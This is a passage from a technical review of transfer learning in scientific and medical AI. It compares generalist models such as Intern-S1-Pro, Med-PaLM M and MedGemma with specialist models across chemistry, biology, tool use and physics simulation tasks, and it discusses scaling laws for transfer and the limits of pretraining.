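The developers then added a stage before fine-tuning in which the model learned from about 4 million unlabeled biological sequences, and the same fine-tuning worked much better. The added stage also relied mainly on LoRA, so small additions to the model were enough to hold the knowledge of sequences that its training on text hadn't supplied.

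### What a text-trained start is worth

Li and colleagues trained four versions of a 600-million-weight network on scientific data when they developed LOGOS, the model with one notation for proteins, molecules and materials. The versions differed in which parts started from the weights of Qwen3, an Alibaba language model, and which started from random weights. The table shows how well the molecules each version designed for protein pockets were predicted to bind.

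| Parts that started from text-trained weights | Binding score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | −6.91 |
| Input layer | −6.78 |
| Input layer and main layers | −7.21 |
| Whole network | −7.43 |

Starting from a fully text-trained network improved the score by 0.52. By comparison, the 8-billion-weight version of the finished LOGOS scored only 0.12 better than the 1-billion-weight version. The text-trained network also learned faster and ended with a lower training error.

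The input layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, did not help on its own. That makes sense, since how English uses the letter C has little to do with carbon. The improvement came with the main layers, which combine information from different positions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that language and scientific notation share some abstract structure.

They may be right, but the main layers also store facts, and a language model's training text probably includes a lot of SMILES. Testing for general circuits would require a language model trained on text without any chemistry, or a network pretrained on artificial sequences. Pretraining on text also doesn't help with every kind of data. It made no difference to the final accuracy of the language model BERT on neutrino events.

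Li and colleagues also mixed ordinary text into the scientific training data. In networks with 600 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, the designed molecules got worse as more text was added. They attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that must retain its English ability has less room for chemistry. But if they kept the total amount of training fixed, adding text would also have reduced the chemistry data, which could explain the decline too.

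NatureLM, an earlier scientific model, presents every task as a written English instruction. Li and colleagues compared it with LOGOS on retrosynthesis, working out which ingredients would react to form a given molecule. Among models with 1 billion weights, NatureLM's first answer was right more often (68.6% against 64.0%). With 8 billion weights, LOGOS's first answer was right more often (74.8% against 70.2%). But the right answer was among NatureLM's first three much more often (85.9% against 75.6%). The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of English, but it gives no clear reason to leave English out.

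### Knowing about biology and reading DNA

A language model may know a lot of biology and still be unable to interpret a sequence. *Biology-Instructions* tested general language models on 21 tasks, such as finding a gene's promoter or predicting how stable a protein is. GPT-4o did no better than much smaller open models. Newer or larger models in the same family did about as well as older or smaller ones, so getting better at language hadn't made them better at reading sequences.

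*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes a more recent comparison. The model is a mixture of experts with a trillion weights, trained on text, images and data from many sciences. The table compares it with two leading general models of the time, though newer general models may do better.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
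| Small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |

The general models came much closer to Intern-S1-Pro on molecules and materials than on biological sequences. Perhaps this is because chemists write about individual molecules by name, while hardly anyone writes about a particular stretch of DNA. If so, facts learned from text do help with molecules. But Intern-S1-Pro was trained on data made for the sequence tasks, so much of its lead on them may come from that training.

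High scores on such tests can also overstate what a model understands. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026) warns that training a model to give a short answer to a long sequence encourages it to memorise which answers go with which sequences instead of learning the biological steps between them.

Training on sequences can still help with tasks beyond the original ones. *Biology-Instructions* fine-tuned its model, ChatMultiOmics, on 1,000 examples of each of four new tasks that involve describing proteins in words, and compared it with a protein model trained on 46,000 to 116,000 examples per task. Scores measure overlap with reference answers, and 1 is a perfect match.

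| Task | Protein model | ChatMultiOmics |
|---|---|---|
| Protein function | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| General description | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Catalytic activity | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Domains and motifs | 0.46 | 0.44 |

ChatMultiOmics performed best on catalytic activity, meaning which reaction an enzyme speeds up. One of its 21 original tasks was to classify enzymes by these reactions, so it had already learned much of what it needed. To measure the transfer, the developers would also have to fine-tune the original Llama model on the same 1,000 examples.

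### Four scientific tasks in one model

The LOGOS experiment, which compared joint with separate fine-tuning on four tasks, is a more direct test of whether sciences help each other. The tasks were retrosynthesis, designing molecules for protein pockets, finding those pockets, and generating porous materials called metal-organic frameworks. Joint fine-tuning did better on every measure that Li and colleagues used.

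It is hard to judge how much this matters, because the gains appear only in a bar chart, with no figures in the text. The paper also doesn't state whether the joint and single-task models received the same amount of training. The final joint model made eight passes through the mixed data. If each single-task model also made eight passes through its own data, the joint model took more training steps in total. In that case, as with WANDER, the experiment couldn't show whether more training on the target task would have helped as much.

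Some of the tasks overlap. A metal-organic framework consists of metal clusters joined by small organic molecules, and LOGOS writes those molecules in the same SMILES notation as drugs. Training on chemical reactions could therefore teach it about valid molecules and help it generate materials. Li and colleagues also suggest that training on a mixture of tasks acts as regularisation.

Another of their experiments suggests a common notation isn't enough. They pretrained a 1-billion-weight version of LOGOS on different selections of data and again tested how well it designed molecules for pockets.

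| Pretraining data | Binding score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Everything | −7.64 |
| Without translation examples | −6.25 |
| Without any data on pockets or on molecules bound to them | −3.57 |

The last version had still trained on both proteins and small molecules, in the same notation, yet Li and colleagues describe its performance as near random. Its training data had no examples of which molecules fit which proteins, and it didn't learn this from the rest of the data.

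The translation examples train the model to rewrite the amino acids in a pocket as SMILES. Including them improved the score by 1.39, even though they don't contain any molecules that bind to the pocket. They may help the model apply what it learned about small molecules to proteins, but removing them also reduced the amount of training data, which could explain some of the difference. Even on this simple translation task, the full model got only 48% of the amino acids right.

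### A trillion weights against eight billion

*Intern-S1-Pro* makes the stronger claim that a large enough generalist can beat a specialist trained on the same scientific data. The specialist is the model from *Biology-Instructions*. The table shows some of the 21 tasks, each with a maximum score of 100.

| Task | Specialist | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of mutated fluorescent proteins | 2.57 | 78.14 |
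| Function of enzymes | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Transcription factor binding in human DNA | 24.45 | 54.11 |
| Stability of proteins | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| Whether an RNA and a protein interact | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Family of a non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 |

Intern-S1-Pro beat the specialist on 17 of the 21 tasks, but two tasks, fluorescent proteins and enzymes, account for almost half of its total lead. Without them, its average lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8. The specialist scored 2.57 on fluorescent proteins, which is close to what guessing would give, so it had barely learned that task.

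The specialist is a language model fine-tuned on DNA, RNA and protein tasks together, so the comparison is between a fairly broad model and a much broader one. It doesn't show whether a network trained only on fluorescent proteins would beat both.

The two models differ in many other ways. The specialist has 8 billion weights and learned mainly through LoRA. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion weights and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Its developers started from an earlier model that, according to *Intern-S1* (2025), had trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data. They then trained it on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images. They also reworded the biology examples to make them more fluent, though they say the biological content stayed the same.

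*Intern-S1-Pro* credits the model's larger size and stronger general reasoning. The comparison can't separate these from each other, or from the benefit of learning other sciences. To isolate that benefit, the developers would have to train a second trillion-weight model without the other sciences, which would be very expensive. They could do it more cheaply with a series of smaller models.

They also warn that mixing scientific and general data directly can cause negative transfer and confused reasoning. They therefore rewrote database entries as sentences, varied the wording of the questions and had a strong model write out the reasoning behind bare answers. They also put different standing instructions in front of scientific and general examples so that the model could tell them apart. *Biology-Instructions* describes a similar problem within biology. Its model mixed up tasks, so the team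 added the task's name to 30% of the questions. Both teams evidently found that a model trained on many kinds of data needs to be told which task it is doing, but neither paper measures how much these labels helped.

Two other projects from 2025 trained language models across many sciences. *SciReasoner* (Wang, Tang and colleagues) describes a model pretrained on 206 billion tokens of scientific text and sequences, and reports that learning across disciplines strengthens transfer. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu) presents a set of 1.25 million questions and answers from several sciences. Language models fine-tuned on this set beat the versions their developers had fine-tuned for general use, and larger models benefited more. Because that comparison changes the whole training set, it can't show whether, say, the physics questions improved the chemistry answers.

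### Writing code for four sciences

In *AutoSDT*, Li, Moussa and colleagues (2025) compared training on one discipline's data with training on data from several. They collected 5,404 programming tasks, such as analysing cell data or mapping satellite measurements, from scientists' published code. They fine-tuned a coding model with 14 billion weights on each of four disciplines alone and on all four together, then tested each version on separate problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of three attempts worked.

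| Test problems | Trained on that discipline | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Bioinformatics | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Chemistry | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Geographic information science | 3.7% | 14.8% |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Only geographic information science gained from the other disciplines' data. Li, Moussa and colleagues explain that many problems in that field require general tools, which the model could learn about from data in any of the four disciplines. They suggest collecting data for each discipline separately to build good specialist models.

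These percentages, however, appear to come from a test with only about 27 problems each in bioinformatics and geographic information science. If so, the joint model solved three bioinformatics problems compared with the specialist's five, and four geographic ones compared with the specialist's one. Across all four disciplines, the joint model solved 12 problems and the four specialists solved 11 between them, so one or two lucky attempts could change the result.

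Still, the joint model had roughly four times as much training data as each specialist, so a total of 12 against 11 is a small gain. This is probably because much of what the specialists learned was general programming, which they could have learned from any of the disciplines. The model trained only on geographic data solved as many chemistry problems as the one trained on chemistry, and all four specialists did equally well in psychology and neuroscience.

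### Using scientific tools

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found more transfer between sciences. The team built an environment where a language model can call 1,780 scientific tools, for example to calculate a molecule's shape or look up a material's properties. A typical problem takes at least four steps, and the model succeeds only if it answers every part correctly. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on recorded solutions from one science or from several.

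| Training data | Physics | Chemistry | Life sciences | Materials | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.0% | 28.6% | 24.1% | 7.1% | 23.4% |
| Non-scientific tools | 21.1% | 21.0% | 20.1% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| Physics | 30.5% | 31.5% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 28.2% |
| Chemistry | 24.8% | 35.6% | 31.2% | 20.0% | 28.2% |
| Several sciences | 33.0% | 35.2% | 31.0% | 9.1% | 30.1% |

Training on physics alone or chemistry alone improved results in every science. Training on non-scientific tools, such as web search and calendars, worsened results in every science and lowered the overall score by 4.9 points. So the gains didn't come from learning to use tools in general.

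Shen and colleagues believe that scientific examples teach habits such as checking constraints and keeping numbers precise. In one engineering problem, the model trained on scientific tools checked a force in both directions, as the question required. The model trained on generic tools calculated the relevant quantities but left out part of the answer. Learning to recover from mistakes also helped, since removing examples of failed tool calls followed by corrections reduced the overall gain from 6.7 points to 3.2.

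The case for training on several sciences at once is weaker. The mixed model was the best overall mainly because it was the best at physics, which makes up 42% of the test. The chemistry model was slightly better than the mixed model at chemistry and the life sciences, and much better at materials (20.0% against 9.1%), though the materials gap amounts to only about four of 37 problems. But on this evidence, a laboratory that only wanted a chemistry assistant would have no reason to add physics to the training.

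Some of the smaller transfers could also be due to chance. Physics training raised the life sciences score by 0.9 points, which is less than one problem out of 32. The paper's main text doesn't report how many examples each single-science model trained on, so the mixed model may also have trained on more examples.

### Why the results differ

Model size explains part of the disagreement. In *AutoSDT*, the model with 14 billion weights stopped improving after about 2,500 examples, while one with 32 billion kept improving up to the full dataset of more than 5,000. The comparison between disciplines used the 14-billion model, which gained little from the extra data. Fine-tuning even made a version with 7 billion weights solve slightly fewer problems. But the model in *SciAgentGym* has only 8 billion weights and still benefited from training on other sciences, so a small model doesn't rule out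 transfer.

The amount of overlap between tasks probably matters more. Chemistry training helped most with materials, where many of the same calculations apply, and least with physics. LOGOS could reuse small molecules in its porous materials, and ChatMultiOmics could reuse what it had learned about enzymes. In *AutoSDT*, by contrast, training on any discipline could teach the general programming skills, and the specialised ones, such as handling a particular kind of map data, were of little use elsewhere, so adding a second science would bring in few useful skills that the first one lacked.

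Some of what looks like shared knowledge may also be familiarity with a format. *SciAgentGym* trained and tested its models in the same environment, with the same way of calling tools and similar error messages. A model trained only on physics could have learned how that environment works and then done better at chemistry without learning any chemistry. Training on calendars and web search would have taught a model different conventions, which might be why scores fell. The multiple-choice format may have had a similar effect in reinforcement learning on school subjects.

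Shen and colleagues could test this by adding non-scientific tools to their environment and training on them. If chemistry scores rose as much as they did after physics training, the model would mostly have been learning the format. But the fine-tuned model also improved by 4.9 points on the same problems without tools, so it must have learned something besides how to call them. A smaller version, with 4 billion weights, improved by only 0.4 points without tools but by 5.5 with them, which looks much more like learning the environment.

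## Do generalist biomedical models match specialists?

Generalist medical models come close to the best specialist models on many tasks and beat them on some. Few experiments test whether training on one kind of medical data improves a model's performance on another, and their results are mixed.

### How scans, DNA and text enter one network

A generalist medical model may have to find a collapsed lung in an X-ray, spot a mutation in sequencing data and answer a question about a patient's notes. An X-ray is a grid of brightness values, a CT scan is a stack of these grids, and sequencing data consist of short, overlapping stretches of DNA.

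Like Gato, most of these models convert everything into tokens. In Google's Med-PaLM M, described in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Tu, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), a vision network turns each image into a series of tokens, which the language model reads along with the words of the question. AlphaGenome reads DNA letters directly, but Med-PaLM M's developers present the sequencing data around a possible mutation as an image, which the model sorts into one of three classes. The model gives every answer as text, so it makes a diagnosis by answering a multiple-choice question.

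A common format lets the tasks share most of the network, but it can lose information. Med-PaLM M shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, while a model specialized for mammograms could use images at a much higher resolution.

### Med-PaLM M against published specialists

Med-PaLM M was the first large test of a generalist medical model, with 14 tasks and more than a million examples. Google started from PaLM-E, a general model of text, images and robot data, and fine-tuned all its weights on the 14 tasks together. It made three versions, with 12, 84 and 562 billion weights. Tu and colleagues found published results they could compare it with on 12 of the tasks, and Med-PaLM M beat the best published result on five of those.

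The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the tasks. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | Best published result | Med-PaLM M |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about radiology images (F1) | 78.10 | 89.28 |
| Mammogram classification (AUC) | 64.50 | 71.76 |
| Findings in chest X-ray reports (F1) | 24.40 | 26.71 |
| Chest X-ray classification (AUC) | 81.27 | 79.09 |
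| Small insertions and deletions in DNA (F1) | 99.40 | 97.04 |
| Medical exam questions (accuracy) | 86.50 | 69.68 |

The gap on DNA is larger than it looks, because Med-PaLM M fell 2.96 points short of a perfect score, about five times the specialist's shortfall of 0.60. On X-ray reports, Med-PaLM M was better than the specialist at stating the right findings but scored lower on how closely its wording matched the radiologist's (32.31 against 39.48).

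The exam result is weak evidence about the effect of breadth, because Med-PaLM M was compared with Med-PaLM 2, which builds on a newer language model. Med-PaLM M did better on exams than earlier medical versions of PaLM, its base language model.

The Med-PaLM M column also shows the best score from the three model sizes on each task, and no single size achieved all of them. The 84-billion-parameter version produced the figures for X-ray reports and DNA, but scored only 46.11 on the exam questions.

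PaLM-E did worse on all 14 tasks without the medical training. This shows that medical data helps, but the whole improvement on each task could come from that task's own examples.

### Two tasks on the same X-rays

Tu and colleagues tested transfer directly only once. They trained another 84-billion-parameter version of their model without chest X-ray classification, then compared how well the two versions wrote X-ray reports.

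| Score | Trained on all tasks | Without X-ray classification |
|---|---|---|
| Reports: 14 findings, pooled (F1) | 53.56 | 52.94 |
| Reports: 14 findings, averaged (F1) | 39.83 | 38.92 |
| Reports: findings and how they relate (F1) | 26.71 | 26.08 |
| Reports: matching words (BLEU-1) | 32.31 | 31.72 |
| Classification (AUC) | 78.35 | 73.88 |
| Classification (F1) | 36.83 | 43.97 |

Without the classification task, all nine report-writing scores fell by 0.28 to 1.00 points. This is positive transfer, but it is small, and the comparison doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

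The X-ray result is weak evidence for transfer across modalities, because labelling and report writing both use the same collection of X-rays and both require identifying what is wrong in them. A label for fluid around the lungs directly provides a finding that the report should mention. The drug assays on OX1 and OX2 had a similar advantage, since they shared many molecules. To test whether skin photographs or DNA help with X-rays, the researchers would have had to remove those data instead.

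Surprisingly, the last row shows that the version that never trained on classification had a higher F1 for classification, but a lower AUC. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images, while F1 depends on its final yes-or-no answers. Training on classification may therefore have improved the ranking but made the answers worse, for example by making the model answer yes too rarely. Tu and colleagues emphasise that the model learned to classify from writing reports, which is a fair reading, but training on classification data lowered the F1 for classification.

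### BiomedGPT and MedGemma

In *BiomedGPT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model on medical images, literature and notes, intending users to fine-tune it for each task. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 85.2 for a fine-tuned BiomedGPT on SLAKE, the set of radiology questions in the first row of the Med-PaLM M table. *Hulu-Med* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists only 13.6, apparently for BiomedGPT without that fine-tuning. The two papers may also have scored answers differently, but BiomedGPT's best results clearly come from fine-tuning the broad model into specialists.

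According to *Scaling Up Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2025), a larger BiomedGPT answered 88.1% of SLAKE questions correctly, about 2% better than a much smaller version. But BiomedGPT models didn't beat the best earlier results on two of the datasets tested.

MedGemma is a family of smaller models that Google released for others to adapt. The first version left out DNA and three-dimensional scans. Google compared MedGemma's single image network with the separate networks it had already built for chest X-rays, skin images and pathology (tissue under a microscope).

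| Images | MedGemma's image network (AUC) | Separate network (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 13 findings | 0.844 | 0.824 |
| Skin, 79 conditions | 0.881 | 0.843 |
| Pathology, 8 tasks | 0.878 | 0.897 |

The shared network performed better on chest X-rays even though it used much less detailed images. It performed worse on pathology, but a shortage of pathology images is unlikely to be the reason, since pathology supplied about 98% of its medical training pairs. Neither result measures transfer, because the networks differ in design and training data.

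Fine-tuning brought MedGemma close to other specialist models. Its score for classifying pieces of tissue rose from 32.8 to 94.5, against 97.3 for Virchow, a pathology model.

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google added CT and MRI volumes, whole pathology slides and laboratory reports to the 4-billion-weight model's training without making the model larger. The score for describing slides rose from 2.2 to 49.4, almost level with a specialist model's 49.8, and accuracy at grading diabetic eye disease rose from 64.9% to 76.8%. But the SLAKE score fell from 72.3 to 59.8, and accuracy on questions about research abstracts fell from 73.4% to 67.6%.

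Google links the drop on SLAKE to the model becoming "more of a 'medical generalist'", but notes that the test only counts matching words. Interference in a small network is a plausible cause, but Google also changed the prompts and other parts of the training, so the comparison can't confirm it.

### Training with and without other kinds of scan

Newer generalists lead models from other groups on many tests. Hulu-Med, which covers text, images, three-dimensional scans and video, beat other open models on 27 of 30 tests. *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (Bappy, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the best or joint-best result in 24 of 25 settings, with a network that shares some parts between kinds of scan and keeps others separate.

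Jiang and colleagues also trained five specialist models, for ultrasound, skin photos, microscope images and two kinds of eye scan. Hulu-Med beat all five. This comes closer to a matched comparison, but they show the results only in a chart and don't state whether the specialists got equal training. All five kinds of image were also scarce in the training data, so the result may not hold for common ones such as chest X-rays.

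In another experiment, removing general text, general images or medical text from the training data made Hulu-Med worse. Performance also rose steadily with the amount of data, so some of the loss may come from training on less data.

In *Generalist-Specialist Mixture-of-Experts for Rare Pathology Detection in Multimodal Imaging*, Kaiser, Braunmiller and colleagues (2026) used 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images with 165 possible labels. They trained one network on all three kinds of scan, then made three copies and fine-tuned each on one kind.

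| Model | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate networks without the shared start | 0.639 |
| One large network for all scans | 0.756 |
| Separate networks fine-tuned from a shared one | 0.764 |
| The same, with the shared network kept alongside | 0.770 |

The specialist models needed broad training first, much as the Toyota Research Institute's robot specialists did. Specialising then improved results for ultrasound and lung CT but worsened them for all eight groups of MRI scans. For one pituitary condition, the F1 score fell from 0.727 with a single network for all scans to zero with a specialist.

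Keeping the shared network alongside the specialists raised the overall score only slightly, but it let the model detect six rare conditions on which every other model had scored zero. For one of these, an injury to the middle of the foot with 37 training images and 8 test images, F1 rose to 0.60. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this to information from the other kinds of scan. They may be right, but the shared network had also trained on the MRI scans, and combining two networks often helps even without other kinds of data. To rule out that explanation, they would need to try a second network trained only on MRI.

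The large network for all scans also scored zero on the six conditions, so joint training alone wasn't enough. This fits a warning in the review *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) that common diseases can obscure the subtle signs of rare ones when a model trains on very diverse data.

Training data from outside medicine can help too. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) compares DINOv2, pretrained on ordinary images, with RETFound, pretrained for the retina. When the models had the same number of weights and were fine-tuned the same way, DINOv2 was generally better at detecting eye diseases, but RETFound was generally better at predicting diseases elsewhere in the body from pictures of the eye.

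### General-purpose models against medical ones

Many medical papers use "generalist" for a general-purpose model such as Gemini and "specialist" for any model with extra medical training, even one that covers all of medicine. Their comparisons therefore test whether medical training still helps, and the answer differs between text and images.

In Google's tests, the much larger Gemini 3 Pro answered 95.1% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 69.1% for MedGemma 1.5. MedGemma was better at grading diabetic eye disease (76.8% against 63.4%) and at detecting conditions in MRI scans (64.7% against 55.5%, where guessing gives about 50%). This may be because the web contains plenty of medical text but few labelled scans. MedGemma had also trained on data from the same sources as these two image tests.

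Comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from controls for size. *Medmarks* (2026) finds that medical fine-tuning improved results on most of its datasets. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two medical models, but the general model Qwen3-8B had the best average in its tests. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of research articles, only one pair of models differed significantly.

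A general model can therefore outperform a medical one if it is newer or larger. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on clinical cases, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model.

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared 18 general and medical models that handle images and text, mostly within the same model families. Without fine-tuning, the medical models were 7 points better at answering questions about images and 4 points better at diagnosis, though the difference in diagnosis could have been chance. After fine-tuning on kinds of image that the medical models had rarely or never seen, the general models did 5 to 6 points better, but only the difference in answering questions was statistically significant. Medical pretraining may therefore make a model less adaptable. For kinds of image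 familiar to the medical models, the researchers compared fine-tuned general models only with medical models that hadn't been fine-tuned, which favours the general ones.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US physicians preferred answers from OE, a specialised clinical tool, to those from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which system had written each one. The paper attributes this to engineering and customisation, so the result isn't evidence that narrower training works better. It also contradicts an earlier study in which general models beat OE.

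### When close to the best is good enough

A clinic chooses among systems it can buy, check and maintain, and it would need many of them, from different teams, to match the best published result on each of Med-PaLM M's tasks. *Super-Generalist* (2026) notes that specialist models can be very accurate, but that extending them to a new task often means labelling new scans and retraining from scratch. If a clinic has no specialist model for skin photographs, a generalist that scores slightly below the best published result may still improve its care.

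How much accuracy a clinic can give up depends on the task. At detecting collapsed lungs, a fine-tuned MedGemma was right 87.8% of the time and the best specialist 88.9%, a difference of about one X-ray in a hundred. Some clinics might accept that to have fewer systems to maintain, but few would accept Med-PaLM M's much larger shortfall on DNA when they could use a specialist program instead. Tu and colleagues expect generalists and specialists to work together, as doctors do.

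Using one system for everything also means that a single update can affect every task. When Google updated MedGemma, some scores rose and others fell, so a clinic that relied on it would have to recheck every task after each update.

A model can be good enough for a clinic without any positive transfer. Med-PaLM M comes close to the best specialist at reading X-rays, but as with the chemist's solubility network, training on the other tasks could have made it worse, and its size may make up for the harm. To find out, Google would have to train the same network on each task separately.

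## Do tasks with little data gain most?

Tasks with little data often gain most. Data from other tasks can make up for measurements a task lacks, so the gain should shrink as the task's own dataset grows. The example with two averages followed this pattern. The same effect may explain why pretraining helped so much with Aurora's air pollution forecasts and why multilingual training mainly benefits languages with little text. But in some tests on scientific data the pattern was reversed, and pretraining on related data can make results worse even when the target task has only a handful of examples.

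### Measuring transfer in extra data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measure the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain error after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and the same network trained from scratch needs 5,000 to reach that error. Pretraining was then worth 4,000 extra examples, which they call the effective data transferred.

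The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, some had first learned from ordinary text, and others from an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

T = k × D^α × N^β

Here T is the effective data transferred, D is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning (both in characters), and N is the number of weights. For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For the mix of text and code, k is 210,000, α is 0.096 and β is again 0.38.

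For a model with 40 million weights that was trained on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python, D^α is about 9.68 and N^β is about 774, so T is 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or about 142 million characters. That is about 475 times as much Python as the model actually had. Hernandez and colleagues measured curves that give about 1,000 times for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide. The table applies the formula to larger amounts of Python.

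| Python for fine-tuning | Worth of pretraining on text | Worth of pretraining on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million (475 times) | 546 million (1,818 times) |
| 3 million | 215 million (72 times) | 680 million (227 times) |
| 30 million | 326 million (11 times) | 849 million (28 times) |

With 100 times as much Python to train on, pretraining on text is worth slightly more than twice as many characters of Python, but that is only 11 times the Python the model already has. Pretraining data more closely related to Python are worth more at every size. The exponents also imply that using 10 times as many weights increases the effective data gained from pretraining about as much as using 100 times as much Python.

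Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python, so the numbers may be very different for proteins or weather. The formula also stops working once the model has more than about a tenth of the Python code it could make good use of.

### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining made the smallest models, which had 1 million weights, worse than models trained from scratch when there were more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. Adding still more Python didn't let the pretrained models catch up. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pretraining seems to leave the weights unable to adapt well. The researchers did little to tune the settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might have solved the problem, and larger models might not have it. Ossification may also explain why the network that Elsharkawy and colleagues pretrained on particle jets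 lost its advantage once it had plenty of data on molecules.

More pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a language model that kept improving throughout 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than a version stopped at 2.3 trillion. Both versions were heavily pretrained, so this is evidence only against pretraining for too long.

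### Tests on scientific data

The clearest support for the hypothesis in science comes from models that predict the energy of a molecule. Chemists can calculate this energy with a fast approximate method or a slower, more accurate one. In *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025), pretraining on 174,000 approximate results cut the error by 92% when the model was then trained on 1,000 accurate results, and by 70% when it was trained on 100,000. The gain probably stayed large because both methods estimate the same quantity. A model trained on 45,000 approximate and 1,000 accurate results was more accurate than one trained on 10,000 approximate and 100,000 accurate results.

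The gains were smaller when the target was less like the pretraining data. In *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading*, Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two simulators pretrained mostly on fluids. One target was the effect of an explosive shock on layers of different materials, with 100 to 1,600 simulations for training. The other was the spread of cracks in tungsten, with 4,000 to 64,000.

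Pretraining helped Poseidon on both targets, shocks and cracks. The gain was largest with the fewest simulations, but even then it only halved the error. Pretraining helped the other simulator, MORPH, slightly on shocks but made it worse on cracks. On shocks, MORPH without pretraining beat the pretrained Poseidon at every amount of data, so the choice of network mattered more than pretraining.

For recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), the gain from pretraining grew with more task data. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten fine-tuned pretrained models with the same networks trained from scratch, using between 2% and 100% of each task's training data. The average gain rose from 0.4% with the least data to 8.2% with all of it. All ten models gained when they had at least a quarter of the data.

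Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough labelled examples to connect its general features to a particular task. Or perhaps neither version could learn much from 2% of the data, which would leave little room for a difference. The gain would then be small with very little data or a great deal of it, and largest somewhere in between. Even the full brain datasets may be too small for the gain to start falling. Standley and colleagues also found that vision tasks gained less from joint training when they cut the training data to 5%.

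Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the same kind of formula to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Fine-tuning a pretrained model reduced the data needed on all six tasks, but on three tasks close to the pretraining data, pretraining multiplied the effective size of large datasets by more than that of small ones. For these three tasks, the exponent on the amount of target data was between 1.78 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for text and Python. An exponent above 1 means that doubling the target data more than doubles the effective data transferred. For a more distant task, detecting structural heart disease, the exponent was 0.42.

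These exponents are less reliable than the ones for Python, because the researchers fitted them to randomly chosen points on smoothed curves. Effective data can also exaggerate a gain. If a network trained from scratch has almost stopped improving, it may need an enormous amount of extra data to close even a small gap.

Drug assays are another exception, though a weak one. Adrian and colleagues found that KERMT, a pretrained chemical model, performed about as well as Chemprop on training sets of fewer than 60,000 examples and better on larger ones. They had considered the opposite idea, that pretrained chemical models do best when data are scarce. They think KERMT made better use of more data because it has about ten times as many trainable weights.

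### Sixteen simulations of a new equation

A September 2026 study, *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, tested whether pretraining on related equations helps with a new one. It used five equations for quantities that vary along a line. Two are simple cases of spreading and transport. The other three are Burgers' equation, KdV (a model of shallow-water waves) and Allen–Cahn (a model of how mixed materials separate). Each of these three served in turn as the target, and the researchers varied two other things:

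- **The pretraining data.** These were the other four equations, a fixed random rule that turns smooth curves into other smooth curves, pairs of unrelated smooth curves, or pure noise. A network with random starting weights served as the baseline.
- **The amount of target data**, from 1 to 16 simulations.

The network's design, size and amount of pretraining stayed the same. The table gives the errors with 16 target simulations. An error of 0 means a perfect forecast.

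| Pretraining | Burgers | KdV | Allen–Cahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.427 | 0.055 |
| The other four equations | 0.186 | 0.473 | 0.185 |
| A fixed random rule | 0.088 | 0.428 | 0.048 |
| Unrelated pairs of curves | 0.79 | 0.797 | 1.184 |
| Pure noise | 0.95 | 0.994 | 1.370 |

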